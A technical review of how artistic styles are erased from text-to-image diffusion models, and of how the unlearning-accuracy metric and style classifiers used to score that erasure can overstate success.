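# Unlearning accuracy and residual knowledge of artistic style in image generators

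## How image generators are made to forget a style

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Much of the research on them uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Such models learn from billions of captioned images collected from the internet, and they learn the styles of individual artists as well as what objects look like. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the words "art in the style of" followed by an artist's name can be enough to get an imitation. By then, several artists' complaints had already led to a lawsuit against the makers of Stable Diffusion.

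Retraining an image generator from scratch without an artist's work takes a great deal of computation and may not remove the style. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses one chosen piece of knowledge or ability, which takes much less computation than retraining. In image generation, this is often called concept erasure, and the artistic style to be removed is the target style.

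### From noise to picture

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. The training program takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At small $t$ the image is slightly grainy, and at the largest $t$ almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise. At each of 25 to 1,000 steps, it uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it.

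Running this process on every pixel of a full-size image is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a compressed version of the image, which a second network decodes into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this design. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input through a series of layers and then expands it again.

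The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each vector into a key and a value, while a third matrix computes a query for each location in the half-finished image. Where a query and a key match well, the layer adds more of that token's value to that location. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) contains maps of these matches, which show which parts of a single picture respond to "bear" and which to "bird".

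One more ingredient, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the caption from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the program combines the two predictions. Leaving out the step number, and writing $\epsilon(x_t)$ for the prediction without a prompt:

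$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)]$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and a scale $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies it. Stronger guidance also makes the samples less varied, a trade-off that *Generative Models* (2026) still lists as a basic property of the technique.

### Three ways to remove a style

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, works on that bracket. It needs no pictures by the artist, only the name. A frozen copy of the original model, marked here with a star, serves as teacher, and 1,000 small training updates push the new model's prediction for the named prompt towards

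$$\epsilon^*(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t)]$$

With $\eta$ at zero, a prompt naming Van Gogh would give the same result as an empty prompt. With $\eta$ at 1, the usual setting, the prediction moves past that point in the direction opposite to Van Gogh's style. As long as the prompt-free prediction stays unchanged, the bracket in the guidance formula changes sign, so the name "Van Gogh" now steers the picture away from his style. The method has two main variants: ESD-x, which retrains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which retrains the others. In a test on Van Gogh, ESD-x removed the style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles nearly unchanged, while ESD-u also removed part of many other painters' styles. ESD-x is therefore the recommended variant for styles, and ESD-u for concepts such as nudity, which should disappear whether or not the prompt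 mentions them.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat the key and value matrices as something one can simply solve for. The user lists concepts to edit, $E$, and concepts to protect, $P$, and the method finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

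For an artist, $c_*$ is a generic substitute such as "art". The first sum makes the artist's name produce the keys and values that "art" produced before the edit, and the second preserves the keys and values for everything on the protected list. The exact solution takes less than a minute to compute. The edit scales to about 100 artists at once. The model's FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), was 14.49 before any removals, 15.09 after 100, and 72.40 after 500.

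A third family of methods retrains the model so that the unwanted prompt behaves like a different prompt. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first finds the weights that matter most to the concept. It measures how steeply the error on the forgotten images changes with each weight and selects the weights above the median, which are about half of them. It then trains only these weights until the noise prediction for the forgotten prompt matches the prediction for a different one, with an ordinary training loss on the remaining images to limit the damage. EraseDiff, introduced in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024), uses much the same forgetting loss but balances it differently against the preserving loss. The gradients of the two losses often conflict when the losses are added together, so EraseDiff computes each update to reduce the forgetting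 loss while staying as close as possible to the step that preservation alone would take. Both methods were first tested on objects and nudity, and a survey of earlier papers' tests in *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) counted no style targets for either.

All of these methods date from 2023 and early 2024 and were built around the U-Net. The field has since moved to transformers trained with a related technique called flow matching, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux (*EraseAnything++*, 2026). These networks often process text and image tokens together, so many of the older methods cannot be applied to them directly. Some of what held for the U-Net still holds. In Flux, according to *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the keys of two prompts changes little, while swapping the values turns a cat into a dog. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) got UCE to work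 on Flux by editing the embedding layers instead of the attention blocks, though traces of some objects, such as churches and gas pumps, remained. ESD-x and UCE are also still standard baselines. *SHIFT* (2026), for example, runs both on Flux, with a UCE edit that removes Van Gogh and protects Monet, Rembrandt and Warhol.

### A name and what it leads to

Most of these methods act on the link between a name and an image. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers through which the prompt enters. SalUn and EraseDiff can change weights anywhere, but their forgetting loss compares the model's predictions under two prompts and doesn't penalise the target style when the prompt omits the name. Breaking the link may also remove the style, or the model may still be able to produce it without the name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) places ESD-x, ESD-u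 and UCE among the methods that redirect the model's guidance and may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

ESD-u fits awkwardly in that group because it leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged and affects prompts that never mention the target. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer exception, a method defined by the images it should suppress. Its training target lowers the probability of any image that resembles the unwanted concept too closely, under every prompt, and preserves the relative odds of all other images. George, Murata and colleagues also fairly criticize most earlier methods for not specifying what the model should produce instead.

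### Three meanings of "forgotten"

That complaint is hard to settle without deciding what forgetting is, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

The weakest form of forgetting is forgetting by name, in which the generator no longer produces the style when a prompt names it. Zhang and colleagues define the task this way. Unlearning accuracy measures this form of forgetting as the share of images from such prompts that a classifier no longer assigns to the target style.

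Loss of ability is a stronger condition, under which the model cannot produce the style by any route, whether the user describes it, supplies part of a painting or searches for an input that happens to work. The paper that introduced ESD came close to promising this when it said that users could not circumvent the method even with access to the weights. A model that fails the condition has residual functional knowledge. "Any route" needs some limit, because a test that supplies the whole style shows little about what the model kept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a generator can combine what it learned from other material with whatever the user gives it.

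The last meaning is equivalence to retraining. For every input, the unlearned model should give the same distribution of outputs as a retain-only model, which is trained in the same way but without the data to be forgotten. Fan and colleagues call retraining the gold standard, as do Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. ESD's inventors designed it to remove a visual concept that the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its data, not to simulate the absence of known items.

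A model that has lost the ability to produce a style cannot produce it when someone names it, but no other implication holds among the three kinds of forgetting. Suppose an engineer adds one line of code that replaces "Van Gogh" with "art" in every prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Prompts that name Van Gogh now give generic art, so unlearning accuracy is high. But the model can still produce the style, and a user who types "village under a swirling night sky, thick curved brushstrokes, deep blue and yellow" gets exactly the picture that the original model would have made. UCE makes a similar substitution inside the network. The one-line fix probably fails the retraining comparison too, because Cho and colleagues report that models trained only on the retained data respond to "Van Gogh" with a consistent style of their own, though not the right one.

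The opposite happens with a real image generator, CommonCanvas, which meets the retraining standard but fails the other two. Its training pictures all carry Creative Commons licences, so it was not trained on any unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, and Bogen and colleagues treat it as a retain-only model for those images. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed data included people's own photographs of the character, from places such as Disney World. A proper retain-only model would have excluded those photographs as well, but someone would then have to decide whether to exclude other cartoon mice or people in costume, and the standard is only as definite as that decision.

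Unlearning can also remove too much. When Fan and colleagues tried simple methods for removing airplanes from a small generator, some methods badly damaged its pictures of other things. The model retrained without airplanes produced unrelated images when asked for an airplane, but its other pictures kept their quality. A generator that produces only static has lost the ability to paint like Van Gogh, but it doesn't behave like a generator that never learned his style, which could still make other pictures.

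### Why style is a useful test

Many researchers study these gaps with objects, faces or nudity, but style has some advantages. A style covers the whole canvas, so even a corner of a painting carries information about it, whereas an object usually occupies one part of a picture. Style is also easy to show or describe without naming anyone, which is important when the method under test works mainly on names.

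Tests for a style also lack a single right answer, since no one picture is the correct response to "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". By contrast, TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors for language models, includes a question about what a writer's parents did for a living, and the only correct answer is "florist and game developer". Gandikota and colleagues saw no direct copies of particular artworks when they studied how Stable Diffusion imitates modern artists, but they had no doubt that it had captured the artists' styles. A model can therefore retain a style without reproducing any known painting, so a tester has to look at many outputs under many conditions.

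Artistic styles are hard to define and to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by creating their own data. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used software to render every photograph in 60 fixed styles. Style and subject therefore vary independently, so a tester who removes one style can check separately whether the model still produces the other 59 styles and whether it still produces subjects such as dogs and horses.

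## How unlearning accuracy is calculated and what it leaves out

UnlearnCanvas is a 2024 benchmark built on 60 styles and 20 kinds of object that Zhang and colleagues assembled. Researchers were still reporting style-removal results on it in October 2026. It produces unlearning accuracy (UA) and several other scores in four steps: training, unlearning, generation and classification.

### From photographs to a score

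The styles are image filters from Fotor, an online photo editor. Some are named after painters or movements, such as Van Gogh, Monet and Cubism, and others have names like Neon Lines and Glowing Sunset. Sixty filters applied to 400 photographs give 24,000 images, each with a caption of the form "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style." In this benchmark, "Van Gogh" therefore means the effect of one filter, which varies much less than the painter's work.

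Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these captioned images for 20,000 steps and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. They also trained classifiers for style and for object, starting from ViT-Large, a network already trained to recognise the contents of photographs. They used each saved copy to generate five images of every style with every object, and kept the copy whose images the classifiers recognised most often. The style classifier identified the prompted style in 98.8% of that copy's images. This copy is the original model in the benchmark, and its UA is about 1% before any unlearning.

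Next, a tester applies an unlearning method to a copy of that model, one target at a time. Zhang and colleagues used 50 of the styles as targets and held back ten for later studies. They used the next style in alphabetical order as UCE's substitute for the target, so a prompt for Van Gogh probably led to a filter named Vibrant Flow.

The unlearned model then generates three sets of images, from prompts that name the target style, prompts that name other styles, and prompts for objects. The classifiers label them all. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the style classifier gives to style $k$ for image $x$, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the style with the highest probability. For a target style $s$ and $N$ images from prompts naming it,

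$$\mathrm{UA}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat y(x_i)\neq s]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) uses $M$ images from prompts that name other styles, where $s_j$ is the style in prompt $j$. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) uses $L$ images from object prompts, where $o_l$ is the requested object and $\hat o$ the object classifier's label:

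$$\mathrm{IRA}(s)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y(x_j)=s_j],\qquad \mathrm{CRA}(s)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[\hat o(x_l)=o_l]$$

The published scores are averages over all the targets. Higher is better for all three, but UA rises when the classifier's label doesn't match the prompt, while the other two rise when it does. UA is therefore easy to get backwards. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target, although the paper's results follow the benchmark's definition.

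### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods, whose UA on styles ranged from 56.90% to 98.58%. The table shows their results for the four methods described earlier. The accuracies are averages over the style targets, while FID, which measures distance from real images, is an average over both style and object targets.

| Method | UA | IRA (other styles) | CRA (objects) | FID (lower is better) |
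|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 65.55 |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% | 182.01 |
| EraseDiff | 92.42% | 73.91% | 98.93% | 81.42 |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 61.05 |

ESD-x and UCE have almost the same unlearning accuracy (UA), but UCE did far more damage. After UCE removed a single style, the object classifier no longer recognised the requested object in more than half of the images. SalUn damaged the other styles least of the four methods, but about one in seven of its images still received the target label. Zhang and colleagues concluded that UA alone gives a skewed assessment of a method.

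A finer test targeted pairs of a style and an object, such as dogs in Van Gogh style. After unlearning that pair, the model should still draw cats in Van Gogh style and dogs in Picasso style. Over 50 such pairs, ESD reached an unlearning accuracy of 91.42%. But only 4.88% of the images were correct when a prompt combined the target style with a different object, and only 14.72% were correct when it combined the target object with a different style. ESD had removed nearly the whole style and nearly the whole object to remove one combination. SalUn did much better on these two kinds of prompt (62.45% and 70.93%), but its unlearning accuracy was only 42.21%.

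That test uses a stricter rule for UA than usual. An image counts as a success only if the classifiers find neither the target object nor the target style in it, so a cat in Van Gogh style would count as a failure if Van Gogh were the target style. Zhang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that pairs are harder to unlearn, but the stricter rule may account for some of the drop.

Two years later, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Compositional Concepts Erasing* but defined UA differently. Their UA is 100% minus the classifier's accuracy on the target object in the styles to be forgotten. After six successive requests, ESD and UCE both scored 100%. Accuracy for the same object in the styles the model should have kept was 11.91% for ESD and 21.77% for UCE, and accuracy for other objects was about as low. Xiao and colleagues therefore rank methods by the harmonic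 mean of UA and the two retain accuracies, which is low if any of the three is low. ESD's harmonic mean was 22.11, compared with 85.81 for their own method.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Some methods now reach the maximum unlearning accuracy (UA) on single styles. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested four methods on ten of the benchmark's styles, including Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Cubism, with 5,000 images per style. Two of the methods, ACE and RECELER, had a UA of 100% on all ten. ACE also kept an average of 98% accuracy on other styles and 95% on objects. Because ACE's UA was already perfect, the improvement they added to it could raise only these retain accuracies, to 99.20% and 97.87%. *RAZOR* (2026), whose method edits selected layers, reports a style UA of 99.26% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.40% on Stable Diffusion 3, with retain accuracies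 above 96%.

Other recent methods score lower. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, report 95.28% over all 50 target styles, up from 92.74% for the method they built on. Objects also remain harder to unlearn than styles. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares 15 methods and variants, and the highest object UA is 94.65%, barely above the 94.31% that UCE reached in 2024. The improvement for objects has been in retention. The method that scored 94.65% kept 91.39% accuracy on other objects and 88.48% on styles, compared with 39.35% and 34.67% for UCE.

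In 2024, unlearning accuracy (UA) separated weak methods from strong ones by about 40 points. It can no longer separate the best style methods from one another, and it would not reflect further improvement in how thoroughly they remove a style.

### What a label throws away

UA uses only the top label for each image and discards the probabilities behind it. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 images from prompts naming Van Gogh, and the classifier gives every image a probability of 0.45 for Van Gogh, 0.46 for Monet and 0.09 for all other styles combined. Every image is labelled Monet, so UA is 100%. If the probabilities were instead 0.46 for Van Gogh and 0.45 for Monet, UA would be 0%, although the images would hardly have changed. A second model, whose images all get a probability of 0.001 for Van Gogh, also scores 100%. The average probability of the target style would distinguish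 these two models, and the classifier already computes the probabilities needed for it. They are only a rough guide to how much of a style an image contains, but they would at least show how close the images came to getting a different label.

The risk grows if a method trains against the same classifier that later scores it, because training could push images just across the classifier's decision boundary. Komaei Koma and colleagues avoided this by using one network to guide style unlearning and the benchmark's own classifiers to score the result.

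UA also doesn't measure what replaced the style. Zhang and colleagues studied this for objects, though not for styles, by recording which label the classifier most often gave to images of each removed object. They called the results unlearning directions. With ESD, that label was "Sea" or "Trees" for most removed objects, because the images had lost any clear object and their wavy textures looked more like sea and trees than like anything else on the classifier's list. With SalUn, which trains the model to respond to the target as if to a different concept, the removed objects' most common labels were spread across 11 classes, and the images still had recognisable outlines.

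Both kinds of result count as success, with one exception. ESD had a rather low UA when the object to be removed was the sea, probably because its blurred images still looked like waves. The score therefore depended partly on which label the classifier happened to give a spoiled image, and similar images could count as successful unlearning of dogs but failed unlearning of the sea.

When a prompt asks for Van Gogh's style, unlearning accuracy (UA) gives the same credit to a plain photograph, a Monet and a smear of colour. Cheng and colleagues remark that accuracy scores "primarily indicate the presence or absence of a concept", and they illustrate this with images from models that had unlearned Monet. When a prompt named Monet together with an object, SalUn sometimes failed to draw the object, while the method that Cheng and colleagues propose drew it without any painting style. Their method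 has a lower UA on styles than SalUn, at 80.12% against 86.26%, but the best FID in their comparison, at 49.14 against SalUn's 61.05. Someone choosing by UA alone would pick SalUn, which draws worse pictures. The proposed method's lower UA is still a weakness, since about one image in five kept the target label.

### Broken generators and untested prompts

A generator that no longer works could still have a high UA. If it answered every prompt with the same static, and the classifier always labeled that static Crayon, UA would be 0% when Crayon is the target and 100% for each of the other 49 styles, an average of 98%. ESD and UCE scored about the same in 2024. IRA would reveal the failure, because only the Crayon prompts, about 2% of the total, would count as correct.

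None of the three accuracies would reveal a failure that appears only when the prompt names the target. If a model produces static whenever the prompt names Van Gogh and otherwise works as before, UA is 100% and the retain accuracies don't fall, because they are measured on prompts that don't mention him. An artist who wants the imitations to stop may be happy with that, but the model would fail the comparison with retraining.

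The retain accuracies cover only the benchmark's styles and its 20 kinds of object. SalUn trains on retained images during unlearning, and Cheng and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to other subjects by generating pictures from 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. The model's FID on these captions was 37.31 before unlearning and 49.74 after SalUn, while their own method, which doesn't train on retained images, lowered it to 34.42. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) complain more broadly in *I-CARE* that researchers measure damage to related concepts inconsistently.

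The random noise from which each image starts also affects the result. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested this for nudity removal by taking prompts that had produced no nudity from one fixed noise pattern and running each again with 20 others. Nudity came back in 7% of the new images with ESD and in 25% with UCE. They did not repeat this test for styles, so the size of the effect there is unknown. UA averages over many images, which makes it more reliable than a single picture per prompt, but at a UA of 99%, one image in a hundred still gets the target label.

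UA estimates how often the target label appears when the prompt names the target, so its largest omission is what the model generates from any other prompt. The method that Dai and colleagues describe scores 95.28% without changing the weights of the U-Net or the text encoder. It looks for words in the prompt that refer to the target and subtracts a matching direction from the encoded text before the text reaches the U-Net. The model can still generate anything the original could if an encoded prompt gets past the filter. Dai and colleagues present the unchanged weights as an advantage, since one model can serve many removal requests, and for a company that controls every prompt they may well be one. But this also means that a model can reach a UA of 95% without losing anything it learned about the target.

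Zhang and colleagues had evidence of this gap from the start. When they added a few tokens found by search to the prompts, the UA of every method fell below 60%. The benchmark's ordinary images could provide a little more evidence. If Van Gogh's style has been removed and a prompt for Monet yields an image that the classifier labels Van Gogh, the benchmark records an error in IRA. Counting those errors by label would show whether the removed style appears where no one requested it, without requiring new images.

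### Why researchers still use it

Much of this criticism concerns what people infer from UA, but the score is useful for the narrow thing it measures. It needs no human judges and no second model trained without the style. Once the classifier exists, a tester only has to generate images and label them. The full study by Zhang and colleagues took about 60,000 GPU-hours, but that covered nine methods, 70 single targets and several harder tests, and anyone scoring a new method can reuse their data and code. Human judgement takes more work. Komaei Koma and colleagues had people check their results on nudity, which required them to look at 20,000 images.

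UA can also be very precise. If none of 5,000 images gets the target label, the true rate for those prompts is very probably below 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues reported a variance below 1% across their results. Results vary more between research groups. In the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, ESD had a UA of 95.50% and a CRA of 85.01%, compared with 98.58% and 93.96% in 2024. The choice of ten styles cannot explain the whole gap, because ESD's CRA was below the 2024 average for every one of them. Differences of two or three points between papers therefore mean little.

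The prompts are also realistic. Someone who wants an imitation of a painter will usually start by typing the painter's name, and artists who complain about a generator are often complaining about this. For such a user, UA measures the right thing, provided the classifier labels images roughly as a person would.

Zhang and colleagues, who created the benchmark, treat UA as one measure among several. Their public results page also lists both retain accuracies, FID, running time, memory and storage. These figures show drawbacks that UA omits. For example, ESD needed 6,163 seconds per removal, while UCE needed 434. None of them measures whether the model can produce the style from a prompt that doesn't name it.

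A low unlearning accuracy is more conclusive than a high one. If the classifier judged the images correctly, SalUn's 2024 score showed that its models could still produce the styles that kept appearing. ACE's score of 100% shows only that the classifier no longer detects the style when the prompt names it. Finding out whether the model can still produce the style requires a separate test.

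## How reliably classifiers, similarity scores and people recognise a style

A high unlearning accuracy (UA) means that a style no longer appears when a prompt names it, provided that the checker can recognise the style. The checker may be a trained classifier, a similarity score, a person, or a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. All of them make mistakes, and there are some figures on how often classifiers do.

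### Classifiers and unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on real art can do badly on generated images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ViT-Large network on WikiArt, a collection of works by many artists, and it correctly identified the style of 85.4% of artworks it had not seen. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on WikiArt and used it to generate images in the same styles. The classifier matched only 56.7% of these images to the style named in the prompt.

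The benchmark's own classifier did much better, but it was tested on the output of a generator trained on the same filtered images. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with another generator.

In *D-SCOPE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the released classifier on two newer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Both are transformers that can generate an image in one step, and neither was fine-tuned on the benchmark's images. The classifier correctly labelled 9.9% of the SANA-Sprint images and 9.5% of the Nitro images. Random guessing among the 50 styles and one plain category would score about 2%.

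They then trained a new classifier for each generator, which scored 77.5% on SANA-Sprint and 66.7% on Nitro. When they tested each classifier on the other generator's images, accuracy fell to 51.1% and 52.6%. The images did differ by style in ways that a network could learn, so the released classifier had probably learned features specific to the filters. George and colleagues noticed the same problem with the benchmark's "Van Gogh" images, which differ from his paintings in colour, brushwork and composition. They found that the benchmark's classifier did poorly on images that looked more like the paintings.

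Even the new classifiers were unreliable for most styles. Xu and colleagues kept only styles that the classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time in two sets of test images from both generators. Ten of the 50 styles passed, including Van Gogh's but not Monet's or Picasso's.

All these figures use the prompt as the correct label, so they mix the generator's errors with the classifier's. If a prompt asks for Cubism and the generator produces something else, a classifier that labels the image correctly is still marked wrong. Having people label what each image shows avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues did so in a separate test on nudity. Their prompts asked for nudity in 80 of 200 images, but the annotators labelled only 70 of the 200 as nude and 5 as uncertain. Styles would probably produce more uncertain cases than nudity.

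Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, blame unreliable metrics for much of the confusion about which unlearning methods work. Classifiers trained on WikiArt, the type that lost almost 29 points on generated images, are a common judge of style in the work they survey. They trained their own detectors on both real and generated images, which should narrow the gap. The results from the swapped classifiers suggest that it will not close entirely, because training on one generator's images helped only partly with another's.

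### How a weak classifier raises the score

Suppose a share $q$ of the images still shows the target style. The classifier recognises the style with probability $r$ when it is there, and wrongly reports it with probability $f$ when it isn't. Then

$$\mathrm{UA}=1-[\,q\,r+(1-q)\,f\,]$$

If the original model always produces the requested style, $q$ is 1 and UA is $1-r$. With a classifier that recognises 98.8% of these images, UA before any unlearning is 1.2%. With one that recognises 56.7%, it is 43.3%. At SANA-Sprint's rate of 9.9%, UA is 90.1% without any unlearning, which is close to EraseDiff's score in the 2024 benchmark.

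The formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the share of images that still show the style gives

$$q=\frac{1-\mathrm{UA}-f}{r-f}$$

At a reported UA of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 19% of the generated images still show the target style if the classifier recognises 98.8% of images in that style. If it recognises 56.7%, the share is about 34%. This calculation assumes that the classifier recognises a faded style as easily as a full-strength one. It probably doesn't, so the true share may be higher.

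In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) helps reveal a weak classifier, because a classifier that recognises few styles will also miss the styles that the model kept. SalUn's IRA of 90.39% in 2024 shows that the benchmark's classifier recognised at least that share of images in the other styles, so SalUn's high UA scores can't come from a general failure to recognise styles. But IRA is an average, which can hide one badly recognised style, and it doesn't show how well the classifier judges half-erased images.

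A control experiment helps separate unlearning from classifier error. Xu and colleagues suppress a style during image generation by changing one internal feature associated with it, then repeat the test using a feature for a different style. With the settings they selected for SANA-Sprint, unlearning accuracy (UA) was 53.8% with the target style's feature and 3.5% with the other style's feature. The classifier also mislabelled 3.5% of unaltered images on average, so changing the other style's feature did not increase its error rate.

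Other settings had much higher UA. One reached 89.0%, but using the wrong feature still gave 49.5%, so more than half of the apparent forgetting had little to do with the target style. IRA had fallen to 52.6%, another sign of general damage.

Some of the successes were doubtful too. Xu and colleagues show pictures of cats that the classifier assigned to another style even though brushwork, mosaic structure, saturated colour or an etched look from the target style was still visible. They picked these pictures by eye as examples of incomplete suppression, so the pictures don't show how common the problem is.

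A similar thing can happen with objects. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed the flower alpine sea holly from a model. The new images still looked similar to the original flower, but a classifier with 99% accuracy labelled them Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. They argue that the model had moved towards those neighbouring flowers. That may be right, but a fairly small change in the picture could also produce a new label.

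### What CLIP similarity measures

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, often multiplied by 100:

$$S(x,t)=100\,\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

One can test for a style by scoring how similar each image $x$ is to a sentence $t$, such as "An image in the style of Vincent van Gogh", and counting a lower score as better forgetting. This works for any named artist and needs no training examples.

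CLIP scores do not isolate style, because the captions CLIP learns from describe whole pictures. Van Gogh's name often appears in captions for pictures of sunflowers, cypresses and starry skies, so an ordinary photograph of a cypress at night might score higher for "Van Gogh" than a portrait of a sailor painted in his manner. The score can also fall because the picture has become unrecognisable. When a prompt names the target, George and colleagues instead treat a high CLIP score as a good sign, because it suggests that the model still draws the rest of the prompt.

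In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used the Van Gogh sentence to test three autoregressive generators. These generators build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text. The paper's method, Obliviate, adapts the idea behind ESD to these predictions. The table gives the average similarity over 500 prompts, where a lower score means the pictures match the sentence less closely.

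| Method | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 24.52 | 27.32 | 25.65 |
| Negative prompting | 24.40 | 23.63 | 24.55 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, adapted | 23.19 | 23.46 | 24.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.78 | 21.73 | 22.46 |
| EAR | not tested | not tested | 22.59 |
| Obliviate | 20.54 | 22.87 | 21.08 |

Negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion steer each picture away from the style during generation, while the other three methods change the model's weights. On Janus-Pro, fine-tuning and EAR achieved about two thirds of Obliviate's reduction. But with a prompt for a lone cypress, the methods compared with Obliviate still left noticeable traces of Van Gogh's swirling sky. The same happened on Liquid with a prompt for a starry night. On Emu3-Gen, fine-tuning had the lowest score and produced the more neutral portrait of a sailor.

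The scores and the pictures therefore roughly agree about which method removed the most. But the scores don't show whether the style has gone, and a reader who saw only the fall from 25.65 to 22.46 could easily have missed the swirls. The comparison is limited because Shakibania and colleagues show only one prompt per generator and are judging their own method against others.

The scores in the table would be much easier to interpret if it also included a score for pictures unrelated to Van Gogh. George and colleagues calculate something similar for training, a threshold that 90 to 95% of ordinary images fall below. For styles, it was 0.20, or 20 on the table's scale. Every score in the table is above 20, but this doesn't prove that the style survived, because the two groups used different sentences and perhaps different versions of CLIP.

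Other similarity scores have the same problem. Shi and colleagues use LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a vision network. They measure how far the generated images are from real works by the removed artist and treat a larger distance as stronger removal. But the distance also increases when the subject changes, and it would increase if the model produced only static.

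*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces Contrastive Style Descriptors, a measure intended to isolate style. To build it, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues collected about half a million images whose captions contained style tags and trained a network to give images with shared tags similar vectors. The measure compares images with each other, so it doesn't depend on how well a sentence describes a style. It was better than CLIP at finding other works by the same artist in WikiArt. That makes it a more natural choice for testing style removal, but its ability to detect a faint remnant of a style would need a separate check, because this is harder than matching intact artworks.

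### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers have started to replace classifiers with general models that can answer questions about any style. George and colleagues show each image to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and ask whether the image contains the concept. They use 20 prompts per concept and eight images per prompt. They chose this model because a fixed classifier recognises only the categories on its list and often mislabels generated images. On images from the original Stable Diffusion, Qwen's answers agreed better with their own inspection than those of conventional classifiers did, but they give no figures for this agreement.

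In their tests on three styles (cartoon, Van Gogh and Monet), ESD-x had a UA of 70% and UCE only 29%, compared with more than 98% for both in the 2024 benchmark. The benchmark also used different prompts and styles, so the change of judge may explain only part of the gap. Still, it is hard to call UCE a reliable way to remove styles when its score can change by almost 70 points between two reasonable tests.

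Qwen's answers also have a baseline error. The unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an accuracy of 89%, which suggests that about one image in nine would count as forgotten without any unlearning. The generator may cause some of these errors by failing to produce the requested style.

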